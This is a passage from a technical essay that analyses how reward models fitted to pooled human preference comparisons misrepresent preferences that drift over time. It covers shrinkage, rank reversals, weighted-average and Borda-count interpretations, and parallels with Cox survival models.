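The first row is the pair from the standard-error example, with win rates of 95.3% and 26.9%. The fitted utility difference is less than half the mean difference. If the utility difference had been 1 in both periods, A would have won 73.1% of the time.

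This calculation discounts strong preferences the most because win rates cannot exceed 100%. If the first period's difference rose from 3 to 10, the mean difference would rise from 1 to 4.5, but the fitted difference would rise only from 0.45 to 0.55. A already wins 95.3% of the comparisons in that period, so its win rate there can rise by less than five percentage points.

Suppose the utility difference is 2 in the first period and −2 in the second, and each period supplies half the comparisons. A wins 88.1% of comparisons in the first period and 11.9% in the second, and the fitted difference is exactly 0. This matches the mean utility difference, but it is wrong about what people wanted in either period, because they had a clear preference throughout. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that a single reward model fitted to people with different utilities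 represents a "mythical user". Here the mythical user is indifferent, and training on the fitted scores would reward both answers equally.

If the first period instead supplies three quarters of the labels, the fit is 0.80 and the mean is 1. The majority preference now dominates, but the fit still understates the mean preference strength.

### Shrinkage towards indifference

Statisticians call a closely related effect noncollapsibility. An odds ratio can change when we pool groups, even if it is the same in every group. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, describe a treatment that multiplies every patient's odds of an outcome by 10. Without the treatment, the patients' log-odds are spread evenly between −10 and 10. If we average the probabilities separately for treated and untreated patients before calculating the odds, the ratio falls to about 1.6, because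 many patients were almost certain to have the outcome, or almost certain not to, and the treatment barely changes their probabilities. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) gives a milder example, in which a treatment adds 1 to everyone's log-odds. When half the patients start at −1.5 and half at 0.5, the pooled effect is 0.79, and it shrinks further as the two starting points move apart.

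Drifting preferences can hide an improvement in the same way. Suppose people prefer A to B by 3 in one period and B to A by 3 in another, equally large period. The company then rewrites A, which adds 1 to its utility in both periods. A fit to comparisons of the old A with B gives a score difference of 0. A separate fit to comparisons of the new A with B, where the utility differences are 4 and −2, gives 0.20, so the improvement looks only a fifth as large as it is.

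The improvement at least keeps its sign. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that noncollapsibility biases an effect towards zero but never past it. The rewrite raises A's win rate in both periods, so it must also raise the pooled rate. This guarantee applies to an effect that is the same in every period, not to a preference that itself changes direction.

### When the fit reverses the order

In the last row of the table, people prefer A by 4 in the first period and B by 2 in the second, and the first period supplies 40% of the labels. The mean utility difference is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4, in A's favour. But A wins 98.2% of comparisons in the first period and 11.9% in the second, or 46.4% overall, so the fitted utility difference is −0.14, in B's favour.

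A's utility lead in the first period is twice B's in the second, but its lead in the labels is less than twice as large. A's win rate in the first period is 48.2 percentage points above one half, and B's in the second is 38.1 points above. A therefore wins most of the labels only if the first period supplies more than 38.1/(48.2 + 38.1) = 44.1% of them. A has the higher mean utility if that share is above 2/(4 + 2) = 33.3%. When the share is between 33.3% and 44.1%, the fitted model ranks B above A even though A has the higher mean utility.

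With two equally large periods, mean utility and overall win rate always favor the same option. If people prefer A in one period and B in the other, the preference that is stronger in utility also produces the larger lead in win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a broader result for any number of options when every pair is compared equally often. If hidden context shifts each option's utility by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition, the fit ranks the options by mean utility. Real drift may not have this form, since a change in taste can affect one kind of answer much more than another.

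When the periods contribute unequal shares of the labels, the fitted utility difference can also be further from zero than the mean difference. Suppose people prefer A by 0.5 in a period with 90% of the labels, and prefer B by 4 in a period with the other 10%. The mean difference is 0.05, but the fitted difference is 0.25. The second period cancels most of A's average utility advantage but much less of its lead in the labels.

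*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example with two groups of people. Nine tenths of the population prefer the second of two responses by 0.5 in utility. The remaining tenth find it offensive and prefer the first by 10.5. Mean utility favours the first response by 0.6, but the second wins 56% of the comparisons, so the fitted model scores it 0.24 higher. Doubling the offended group's dislike would leave the labels practically unchanged, because that group already chooses the first response almost every time.

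Gölz and colleagues show that there is a limit to such reversals when utilities are bounded. Let every utility lie between 0 and $\beta$. If the pooled labels favour B or are evenly split, A's mean utility can be at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

times B's. For $\beta = 4$ this is 2.07. In the example with differences of 4 and −2, we can set the utility of the less popular answer to 0 in each period. A's mean utility is then 1.6 and B's is 1.2, a ratio of 1.33. To show how bad the problem can become, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority strongly prefers one option and everyone else mildly prefers the others. Every pair is evenly split, yet the minority's favourite has a mean utility that approaches the limit. The limit itself grows roughly in proportion to $\beta$, so it offers little protection when preferences are very strong.

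These reversals are errors only if mean utility is the right standard. In every case, the fit correctly shows which option won more comparisons.

### An approximation for small changes

If preferences changed only a little, a simple formula gives the size of the shrinkage. Let $v$ be the variance of the utility difference across periods. For two periods,

$$v = w(1-w)(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)^2.$$

Expand $\sigma(\Delta_t)$ around the mean difference $m$ and average over periods. The first-order terms cancel because deviations from a mean average to zero, which leaves

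$$\bar p \approx \sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(m)\,v.$$

Shirali and colleagues use this expansion to correct direct preference optimization for differences between people. To turn it into a statement about scores, we convert the change in probability back to log-odds. Near $m$, a small change in probability changes the log-odds by that amount divided by the slope $\sigma'(m)$. The logistic function satisfies

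$$\frac{\sigma''(m)}{\sigma'(m)} = 1-2\sigma(m) = -\tanh\frac{m}{2},$$

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is 0 at 0 and rises towards 1 for large positive values. The fit is therefore

$$\delta^* \approx m - \frac{v}{2}\tanh\frac{m}{2}.$$

The correction pulls the fit towards zero and grows with the square of the gap between the periods. If the mean difference is zero, there is no correction at this order.

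For differences of 1.5 and 0.5 with equal shares, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.25. Since tanh(0.5) is 0.462, the formula gives 1 − 0.125 × 0.462 = 0.942. The exact answer is 0.945. The next table keeps the mean at 1 and the shares equal while the differences in the two periods move further apart.

| Utility differences | Variance | Approximation | Exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.942 | 0.945 |
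| 2, 0 | 1 | 0.769 | 0.802 |
| 2.5, −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.480 | 0.623 |
| 3, −1 | 4 | 0.076 | 0.450 |
| 4, −2 | 9 | −1.080 | 0.203 |

The formula is still usable at a variance of 1, where it is about 4% too low. For differences of 3 and −1, it gives 0.076 instead of 0.450, and in the last row even the sign is wrong. The company's case has a variance of 0.80, which is within the usable range, and the formula gives 0.394 compared with an exact fit of 0.405.

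Two equally large periods also have an exact formula. If the utility differences are $m+h$ and $m-h$, then

$$\delta^* = m + \ln\frac{e^m+\cosh h}{1+e^m\cosh h}, \qquad \cosh h = \frac{e^h+e^{-h}}{2}.$$

For positive $m$, the logarithm is greater than $-m$ and at most 0, so the fit stays between zero and the mean difference. As $h$ grows, the fit approaches zero, but the approximation subtracts a growing multiple of the variance and so eventually falls far below zero.

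An analyst cannot use the formula to recover the mean from the fit if the labels are undated, because the formula requires the variance. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimizes a sum of losses over anonymous labels can estimate the variance consistently. Their correction uses pairs of labels from the same person. The equivalent for drift would be pairs of labels known to come from the same period.

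### A perfect fit to one pair

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to one pair always matches the pooled percentage, as long as both options win sometimes. Its prediction would also hold on a random tenth of the company's file set aside as a test. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that preferences were stable. With score differences of 3 and −1 in the two periods, the fixed model's log-likelihood per label is 0.282 nats (natural-log units) lower than that of a model with a separate difference for each period. Calculating this gap requires the labels' dates.

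Different histories can also lead to the same fit. The fitted score difference is 0.80 if people prefer A by 2 for three quarters of the labels and B by 2 for the rest. It is also 0.80 if they prefer A by 2 for half the labels and are indifferent for the other half, or if they prefer A by 0.80 throughout. The first two histories have the same mean utility difference, although only the first includes a period in which people prefer B.

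In other cases, the means are far apart. Shirali and colleagues use two equally large groups whose preferences always average to two thirds. The version below replaces the groups with two periods.

| A's win rate, first period | A's win rate, second period | Fit | Mean utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 86.7% | 46.7% | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 96.7% | 36.7% | 0.69 | 1.41 |
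| 99.7% | 33.7% | 0.69 | 2.51 |

As the first win rate approaches 100%, the mean difference grows without limit, while the pooled labels stay the same. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that every method that uses only pooled comparisons has this problem. For any such method, there are two sets of rewards whose mean is as far as we like from the method's answer. Their proof covers two annotators and two options, which is equivalent to two equally large periods and one pair.

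These calculations assume that each option has its own score and that each pair has many labels, but neural reward models can behave differently. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs of answers on which annotators disagreed. The one-pair arithmetic predicts small differences in reward for such pairs, but the reward models gave them differences similar to those for pairs on which annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. A network shares its weights across many prompts and may see only a few labels for each pair, so it need not match the percentage for any particular pair. If a trained reward model's differences haven't shrunk, that is therefore weak evidence that people agreed or that their preferences stayed the same.

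### A Boltzmann model with three options

When people choose among three options, the pooled data can show that the model is wrong. In this example, the options are a short, a medium and a long answer, with feature values of −1, 0 and 1. An answer's utility is its feature value times a weight $\theta$, which is 2 in the first period and −2 in the second. Both periods have the same number of choices, and people always see all three answers.

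In the first period, the exponentials of the three utilities are 0.135, 1 and 7.389, which sum to 8.524. Dividing each by the sum gives the choice probabilities. The second period has the same probabilities in reverse order.

| Answer | First period | Second period | Pooled | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (−1) | 1.6% | 86.7% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Medium (0) | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 33.3% |
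| Long (1) | 86.7% | 1.6% | 44.1% | 33.3% |

The average feature value of the pooled choices is 0, so the fitted weight is 0 and the model gives each answer a probability of one third, as in the earlier example with answers of 100, 200 and 300 words. For the medium answer, this is nearly three times the true probability in both periods.

The fitted weight is also the mean of 2 and −2, and all three answers have a mean utility of 0. The fitted model gives the correct mean utility for every answer but the wrong choice frequencies. In each period, people mostly choose one of the extreme answers because it is very attractive to them, but in a model with the average weight, neither extreme answer is ever that attractive.

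The remaining KL divergence from the pooled choices to the fit is

$$2(0.441)\ln\frac{0.441}{1/3} + 0.117\ln\frac{0.117}{1/3} \approx 0.125 \text{ nats per choice.}$$

This misfit is easy to detect. In 100 choices, the model predicts that people will choose the medium answer about 33 times, but they would choose it about 12 times. The misfit is only a small part of the total error, though. A model with the correct weight in each period would gain 0.658 nats per choice over the fixed one. Of that gain, 0.532 nats cannot be detected unless the choices are dated.

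If the first period instead supplies three quarters of the choices, the mean weight is 1 and the fitted weight is 0.69. The model now predicts 29% for the medium answer, still far above its 11.7% share. It predicts 57% for the long answer and 14% for the short one, both below the pooled shares of 65% and 23%.

With equal shares, an analyst could remove the misfit by giving each answer its own utility. If the short and long answers each have a utility 1.325 above the medium one, the model reproduces the pooled 44%, 12% and 44% exactly. The fitted model would seem to describe people with a stable taste for extremes, but it predicts poorly when the options change. If people can choose only between the long and medium answers, it predicts that 79% will take the long one, whereas 88.1% would do so in the first period and 11.9% in the second, an average of 50%.

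Pairwise comparisons lead to the opposite mistake. Each of the three pairs is evenly split over the two periods, so a Bradley-Terry model with equal scores fits perfectly. The same scores predict that each answer will be chosen a third of the time when all three are offered. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that if an annotator follows Luce's choice rule, fitted rewards recover the annotator's "implicit preference distribution", which here would be the shares in the first or second column of the table. The paper also warns that the method can fail for a population with diverse views. In this example, it recovers neither period's distribution nor their average.

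Economists call a weighted average of several Boltzmann models a mixed logit. Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, point out that its components can stand for different people or for one person's changing moods and intentions, and that mixing them produces patterns no single Boltzmann model can match. In the example, each period obeys Luce's choice axiom. In the first period, people choose the long answer 7.4 times as often as the medium one, whether or not the short one is available. The pooled choices violate the axiom, because the ratio of long to medium choices is 3.8 when all three answers are available and 1 when only those two are. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) explains that a mixed logit produces such violations only in the aggregate data.

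The fixed model can also underestimate an option. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) considers the words "dog", "cat" and "feline" for a population evenly divided between people who prefer dogs and people who prefer cats. A model with equal rewards predicts that "dog" gets half the choices against "cat" alone, but only a third once "feline" is added. The dog lovers would still choose "dog", so its true share stays at one half. The same would be true of one person who preferred dogs for half of the labelling period and cats for the other half.

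## The estimate as an average of past and present preferences

A fitted model that is wrong about every period may still summarize all of them fairly, just as 5 is the mean of 2 and 8 but equals neither. If the pseudo-true parameter is an average in this sense, the company's 60% correctly estimates some quantity, and we need to identify that quantity.

### The best approximation as a property of the population

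Suppose the true relation between two quantities is a curve, and an analyst fits a straight line by least squares. No line matches the curve, but one has the smallest average squared error in the whole population, and its slope is a definite fact about that population, like a mean or a median. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) treats this slope as the target of linear regression and drops the assumption that the relation is linear. *Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to maximum likelihood in general. On this view, a model only suggests a loss function, and its parameter becomes a functional, a rule that assigns a number to any distribution of the data. For the company's labels, the rule takes the log-odds of A's pooled win rate and gives 0.405, whatever the history behind the labels.

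Buja and colleagues stress that such a number can be well defined without being meaningful. In their regression of homelessness across 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the coefficient on the percentage of minority residents was 0.12, which hid a change of sign. The association was negative when they reweighted the data towards tracts with few minority residents and positive when they reweighted it towards tracts with many.

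They call a functional well-specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of the regressors (the explanatory variables). If we treat the date as a regressor, the company's estimate is not well-specified, because it would be 1.386 if all the labels came from spring and −0.405 if they all came from autumn. Similarly, two studies that fit a straight line to the same curve can estimate different slopes because they sampled different parts of the curve.

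Economists often accept such targets in practice. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2026) reviewed 36 papers from the *American Economic Review* that fit models by matching averages in the data. In 22 of them, the model had more restrictions than parameters, so different estimators could give different answers if the model was wrong. Fourteen of those 22 papers did not report results from the weighting that would be most precise if the model were correct. This omission makes more sense if economists think every model is wrong and care more about which features of the data the estimate reflects than about precision.

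One criticism of this reasoning is that it starts with an estimator and then looks for a question it answers, when the question should come first. Andrews and colleagues attribute the criticism to the economists Magne Mogstad and Alexander Torgovitsky and accept that it is reasonable for some of the literature. (The statistician David Freedman had similar doubts about estimating the parameters of wrong models.) They reply that because models are usually wrong, researchers have to know what their estimators do, and may reasonably choose among them on that basis.

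The reply works well for a researcher who has compared several estimators and can explain the choice. It works less well for the company, which used maximum likelihood because it is the standard method and never considered how it would combine the spring and autumn data.

Andrews and colleagues also limit their argument to quantities that exist independently of the model, such as the effect of a policy. They give preference parameters tied to a particular functional form as an example of quantities that have no true value if that form is wrong. Drift is a milder case because the Bradley-Terry model may hold exactly within each period, in which case spring and autumn each have a true score difference. The year as a whole still has no true score difference, so anyone who wants one has to define it.

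### The weight on each period

The way the fit combines periods follows from the first-order condition. For one pair, with utility difference $\Delta_t$ in period $t$, the fit $\delta^*$ satisfies

$$\sum_t w_t\big[\sigma(\delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta_t)\big]=0.$$

By the mean value theorem, the difference between two values of a smooth function equals the distance between the two points times the function's slope somewhere between them. So we can write $\sigma(\delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta_t)=\kappa_t\,(\delta^*-\Delta_t)$, where

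$$\kappa_t=\frac{\sigma(\Delta_t)-\sigma(\delta^*)}{\Delta_t-\delta^*}$$

is the average slope of the logistic curve between the fit and that period's true difference. (If the two coincide, $\kappa_t$ is the slope at that point.) Substituting and solving for $\delta^*$ gives

$$\delta^*=\frac{\sum_t w_t\kappa_t\Delta_t}{\sum_t w_t\kappa_t}.$$

The estimate is exactly a weighted average of past and present preferences, however large the drift. Every weight is positive because the logistic curve always rises, so the fit for a single pair must lie between the smallest and largest true differences.

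For differences of 3 and −1 with equal shares, the fit is 0.45 and the weights are far from equal.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Utility difference | 3 | −1 |
| Distance from the fit | 2.55 | 1.45 |
| A's win rate minus the pooled rate | 34.2 points | −34.2 points |
| Average slope $\kappa_t$ | 0.134 | 0.236 |
| Share of the weight | 36% | 64% |

The fit balances the two periods by win rate, and both are equally far from the pooled rate. The first period is much further from the estimate in utility, because the logistic curve flattens as a preference becomes stronger. Between utility differences of 0.45 and 3, the curve rises by an average of only 0.134 per unit. A strong preference therefore counts for less per unit of utility, even though each label counts the same. If the first difference were 10 instead of 3, its weight would drop from 36% to 14%, which is why the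 estimate would barely rise.

The same arithmetic explains the reversal in the earlier example, where the differences were 4 and −2. The first period supplied 40% of the labels but gets 31% of the weight, and A comes out ahead only if that period gets more than a third. In the company's milder case, spring gets 45% of the weight.

The weights in this average depend on the quantities being averaged, as they do in some familiar averages. A geometric mean, for example, takes logarithms, averages them and converts the result back, so it gives large numbers less weight on the original scale. The fit does the same with the logistic function in place of the logarithm, so its weighting is strange only if the goal is to average the utilities themselves.

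An analyst with dated labels can instead fit each period separately and average the two estimates by period share, which recovers the mean utility difference. The analyst can also weight each estimate by its precision, as is common when combining studies. Lopsided comparisons give imprecise estimates of a utility difference, so this method discounts the first period even more heavily.

| Method | Weight on the first period | Estimated difference | Predicted win rate for A |
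|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits, averaged by period share | 50% | 1.00 | 73% |
| One fit to all the labels | 36% | 0.45 | 61% |
| Separate fits, weighted by precision | 19% | −0.25 | 44% |

If preferences had stayed the same, all three methods would converge to the same number, and the analyst could choose between them on precision alone. Here they rank the answers differently. Andrews and colleagues make this point about ordinary and weighted least squares. When the model is wrong, the two methods estimate different things, so neither is the more efficient estimate of a common target. Calling the fit "an average" is correct but incomplete, since two other defensible averages of the same preferences give 1.00 and −0.25.

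### Several parameters at once

The derivation carries over to a model with many parameters. Let $x_{ab}=\phi(a)-\phi(b)$ be the difference in features between two options, and let $\theta_t$ be the period parameter, so that the true utility difference is $\theta_t\cdot x_{ab}$. Applying the mean value theorem to each pair in each period turns the first-order condition into

$$\theta^*=\Big(\sum_t A_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t A_t\,\theta_t,\qquad A_t=w_t\sum_{\{a,b\}}d_t(a,b)\,\kappa_t(a,b)\,x_{ab}x_{ab}^{\top}.$$

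The weight on a period is now a matrix that depends on the period's share of the data, the comparison design and the average slope of the logistic curve for each pair. If every option has its own score and one score is fixed at zero, the inverse exists as long as the comparisons connect all the options.

Once multiplied by the inverse of their sum, the weight matrices add up to the identity matrix, just as ordinary weights add up to one. Their off-diagonal entries let one parameter's value in a given period affect the fitted value of another. These entries sum to zero across all periods, so a parameter can have a net effect on the others' fitted values only if it changes over time.

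This is what happened in the earlier example where people preferred A to B 80% of the time throughout and only their opinion of C changed. Suppose C's utility is 4 below the midpoint of A and B in the first period and 4 above it in the second, and the company compares all pairs equally often. If we describe the options by A's lead over B and by C's distance from their midpoint, the fitted lead is

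$$\tfrac12(1.386)+\tfrac12(1.386)+0.064(-4)-0.064(4)=0.874.$$

The first two terms are the average we would expect. The other two come from the comparisons with C and lower A's predicted win rate over B from 80% to 70.6%. They do not cancel because B's comparisons with C are less lopsided than A's in the first period, and so have a steeper average slope, while the reverse holds in the second. A fitted difference can therefore lie outside the range of the periods' true differences when the model has several parameters, but not when it has only one.

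Regression has the same problem. Andrews and colleagues list common designs, including linear regressions with several treatments and control variables, in which a coefficient may not be a positively weighted average of the effects it is supposed to summarize.

The fit is close to mean utility when changes are small and the company compares the same pairs in the same proportions in every period. All the slopes for a given pair are then nearly equal, and each $A_t$ is close to $w_t$ times one common matrix. For example, the weights for a single pair with differences of 1.5 and 0.5 are 44.5% and 55.5%. This is the best argument for reading fitted scores as averages when drift is slow and mild and the design is stable.

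If an option's utility rises during a period when people compared it with others, and nothing else changes, its fitted score rises relative to every other option's, as an average would, even when the change is large. The rise in utility adds to that option's expected wins and takes wins only from its opponents, so no other option's score can gain as much in the new fit. The score is therefore at least a consistent index of how well people liked an option over the whole collection period, even when the difference between two particular scores is distorted.

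### A precedent in survival analysis

Medical statisticians have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Their standard tool for studying how long patients survive is the Cox proportional hazards model, introduced by David Cox in 1972. It assumes that a treatment multiplies the hazard, which is the death rate among patients still alive, by the same factor at all times. This factor is called the hazard ratio. Real treatment effects often change over time. According to *Efficient and Debiased Learning of Average Hazard Under Non-Proportional Hazards* (Meng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), delayed effects are common in trials of cancer immunotherapy.

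The Cox model's likelihood has the same form as that of a Boltzmann preference model. Each time a patient dies, the Cox model gives every patient still under observation a probability of being the one who died, proportional to $e^{\beta Z}$, where $Z$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and $\beta$ is the logarithm of the hazard ratio. The death corresponds to a choice, and the patients under observation to the options.

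Suppose a two-year trial has equal numbers of treated and untreated patients. The treatment has no effect in the first year and cuts the hazard to a quarter in the second. Deaths are rare, so the two groups remain almost the same size, and there are 100 deaths in each year. Treated patients account for 50 of the deaths in the first year and 20 in the second. A Cox model with a constant effect matches the treated patients' total of 70 deaths out of 200 and estimates a hazard ratio of 70/130, or about 0.54.

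Suppose that half the patients leave the trial after the first year for reasons unrelated to their health. Statisticians call this censoring, because the study never records when those patients die. The second year now has 50 deaths, 10 of them among treated patients. Over both years, treated patients account for 60 of the 150 deaths, so the estimated hazard ratio is 60/90, or 0.67. The treatment works as before but looks weaker because fewer of the observed deaths come from the year in which it helps.

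Struthers and Kalbfleisch proved in 1986 that the estimate from an incorrect Cox model converges to a parameter defined only as the solution of an equation. That solution generally depends on censoring, and Duroux, Chauvel and O'Quigley (2016), in *Conditional survival given covariates and marginal survival*, warn that users of standard software may mistake it for an average over survival times. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, go further and treat censoring as part of the definition of what a study estimates. In two trials with the same underlying hazards and the same changing effect, the estimates can converge to different values if censoring differs, so applying one trial's hazard ratio to the other requires accounting for who left and when.

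In 2000, Ronghui Xu and John O'Quigley proposed a correction that weights each death by the estimated fraction of patients who would still be alive at that time without censoring, divided by the number still under observation. In the example, half as many patients remain under observation in the second year, so each death in that year counts twice. This brings the weighted total back to 70 out of 200 and the hazard ratio back to 0.54.

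Duroux and colleagues show what the reweighted estimate averages. A Taylor expansion of its defining equation gives

$$\beta^*\approx\frac{\int v(t)\,\beta(t)\,dF(t)}{\int v(t)\,dF(t)},$$

where $\beta(t)$ is the true effect at time $t$, $F$ is the distribution of survival times and $v(t)$ is the variance of $Z$ among patients who die at time $t$. With two equal groups, $v(t)$ is the slope of the logistic curve, as in the identity for comparisons, except that the approximation takes the slope at one point instead of averaging it over an interval. Reweighting removes the effect of censoring but leaves the slope in place. If $v(t)$ is nearly constant, the result is close to the plain average of $\beta(t)$. In the example, that average corresponds to a hazard ratio of 0.50, so the repaired estimate of 0.54 is near it but not equal to it.

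The repair also makes the estimate noisier when few patients remain late in a trial, because each late death then has a large weight. Duroux and colleagues reduce the noise by replacing the step-shaped survival estimate with a smooth curve.

Other work replaces the Cox coefficient with a different summary when effects change. Meng and colleagues use the average hazard, which is the probability of dying by a chosen date divided by the average time patients spend alive before it. If 20% of patients die within a year and the average time alive during that year is 0.8 years, the average hazard is 0.25 deaths per person-year. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* includes an average hazard ratio with weights fixed in advance. The value this ratio approaches in large samples does not depend on censoring either, and with one choice of weights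 it is the odds that a patient from one group outlives a patient from the other.

Even a carefully weighted average can combine groups that should be kept separate. Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2022), in *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized*, show that the observed hazard ratio can change over time even when the treatment multiplies every patient's hazard by the same constant factor. Frail patients die first, and they die faster in the group with the higher hazard, so the survivors in the two groups eventually differ. Preference data has a similar problem when the mix of labelers changes, and the weights should then apply to groups of labelers rather than to seasons.

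### Reweighting comparisons to a declared average

For comparison data, the repair starts with two decisions. The company declares how much each period should count, $\pi_t$, and how much each pair should count, $\rho(a,b)$, with each set of weights summing to one. It then gives every label for that pair from that period the weight

$$\frac{\pi_t\,\rho(a,b)}{w_t\,d_t(a,b)},$$

the declared share divided by the actual share, and fits the model by weighted maximum likelihood. With many labels, the scores satisfy

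$$\sum_b\rho(a,b)\,\sigma(s_a-s_b)=\sum_b\rho(a,b)\sum_t\pi_t\,p_t(a,b).$$

This equation includes neither the period shares nor the original comparison design, so two companies whose users have the same history of preferences would estimate the same scores if they declared the same weights, even if they had collected their labels differently.

Suppose the company had collected 1,500 labels in spring and only 500 in autumn. A would have won 1,200 + 200 = 1,400 of the 2,000 comparisons, and the ordinary fit would predict 70%. To count the seasons equally, the company gives each spring label a weight of 2/3 and each autumn label a weight of 2. A's weighted total is then 800 + 400 = 1,200 of 2,000, so the prediction is 60% again. This estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 labels in each season, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.0.

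The method needs the labels' dates and labels for every pair in every period that the company wants to count, because weighting cannot replace missing comparisons. If a new answer was introduced in autumn, its popularity in spring is unknown, and the company has to narrow its declaration or rely on the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the missing preferences.

As in survival analysis, reweighting corrects each period's share but not the effect of the logistic curve's slope, so the result is still an average of win rates, converted to scores. A company that wants mean utility has to correct for the slope as well. If the difference is 3 in the first period and −1 in the second, with equal shares, labels from the first period would have to count 2.09 times as much as labels from the second for the fit to equal the mean of 1. Calculating that weight requires already knowing both differences, so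 it is simpler to fit each period separately and average the scores. If the model holds within each period, the separate fits also do not depend on which pairs the company compared, as long as the comparisons connect all the options.

Mean utility is harder to estimate, though. With 500 labels from each period, the average of the separate fits has a standard error of 0.117, compared with 0.046 for the single fit. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the first period, in which A wins 95.3% of the time and a few labels can change the estimated utility substantially. If A won every comparison in a period, the estimated average would be infinite.

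Whichever average the company prefers, it should choose the weights before it sees the results. Kaido, in *Discussion*, a comment on the work by Andrews and colleagues, notes that researchers who are free to choose weights can pick the ones that favour the conclusion they want, and suggests limiting the choice to a narrower class of weights. The company could report any preference for A between 40% and 80% by changing the weight on spring, and so rank either answer first. Equal weight for each month, or weight in proportion to the number of people who used the product that month, would at least be rules it could state and defend without looking at the labels.

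## The estimate as a vote among preference states

Some researchers treat each preference state as a voter and its period share as its number of votes. The fitted scores then rank the options by Borda count. In an ordinary Borda election, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it.

### The order of the fitted scores

For comparison data, an option's Borda score is its average probability of being preferred to the other options. With $n$ options,

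$$\mathrm{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}\bar p(a,b).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, the fit orders the options by Borda score. Their theorem covers any hidden context, including the date of a comparison. The proof needs only the rule about total wins. In a balanced design every $d(a,b)$ is the same and cancels, so

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(s_a-s_b) = (n-1)\,\mathrm{Borda}(a).$$

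Let $F(x)=\sum_c\sigma(x-s_c)$, where the sum includes every option. At $x=s_a$, the comparison of $a$ with itself adds $\sigma(0)=1/2$, so $F(s_a)=(n-1)\,\mathrm{Borda}(a)+1/2$. Since $F$ is strictly increasing and is the same function for all options, an option with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the equation about wins already appears in Zermelo's work, and credits a 2009 paper by Lowell Anderson and colleagues with the closest earlier version of the theorem. The voting interpretation is now common. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes reward learning from mixed labels as a form of Borda count.

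If the design is balanced within each period too, the pooled Borda score is the average of the periods' Borda scores, weighted by each period's share of the data. Each preference state is then like a ballot with fractional points. A period in which people choose A over B 88% of the time gives A 0.88 of a point and B 0.12. No preference, however strong, can give an option more than one point per pair, so the fit discounts strong preferences.

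The theorem determines the order of the scores but not the size of the differences between them. In the example where only opinion of C changed, people preferred A to B 80% of the time throughout. The fit still ranked A above B, but it predicted 70.6%. The size of the difference matters when a developer trains a language model on the scores. In the standard method, as Halpern and colleagues explain, the ideal result of training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is its score and $k$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. If A and B start out equally likely and $k=5$, the true score difference of 1.386 would make A 1,024 times as likely as B, while the fitted difference of 0.874 would make it about 79 times as likely.

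### When every period agrees

Suppose people prefer A to B in every period, though perhaps by different amounts. For any third option $c$,

$$\sigma(u_t(A)-u_t(c)) > \sigma(u_t(B)-u_t(c)),$$

so A does better than B against every other option, and it also wins most of their direct comparisons. A therefore has the higher Borda score in each period. Averaging over periods preserves the inequality, and by the order theorem the fit ranks A above B. Social choice theorists call this property unanimity. It holds for any number of periods and any period shares, but it can fail when people compare some pairs more often than others.

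It can also fail when the options do not have separate scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Luise Ge and colleagues that a reward model with linear features can rank two answers against the wishes of every annotator, and report that later work extended the result to richer models. Similarly, a model fitted to data from several periods can rank two answers against the preferences people held in every period. Suppose an answer's utility depends on its accuracy and humour. People always value accuracy. Humour matters four times as much, but people like it in one period, which supplies 75% of the labels, and dislike it in the other. Their preferences are strong enough that they almost always choose the answer with the higher utility.

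| Answer | Accuracy | Humour | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 67% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| C | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| D | 3 | −1 | 25% |

A is slightly more accurate than B and equally funny, so people prefer it in both periods. But a linear model fitted to all six pairs gives accuracy a weight of −0.11 and humour a weight of 0.49, so it ranks B above A. The most accurate answer, D, is also the least funny and loses three quarters of its comparisons. The negative weight on accuracy accounts for part of those losses. The comparisons between A and B have little influence on the fit because the two answers differ little in accuracy.

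### Two periods of equal size

The pooled majority for any pair agrees with mean utility when two periods are equally large, because the logistic curve is symmetric, with $1-\sigma(x)=\sigma(-x)$:

$$\bar p>\tfrac12 \iff \sigma(\Delta_1)>1-\sigma(\Delta_2)=\sigma(-\Delta_2) \iff \Delta_1+\Delta_2>0.$$

With only two options, the fitted model ranks them as the majority does, and so agrees with mean utility. With three or more, it ranks them by Borda score, which can disagree with both the majority and mean utility.

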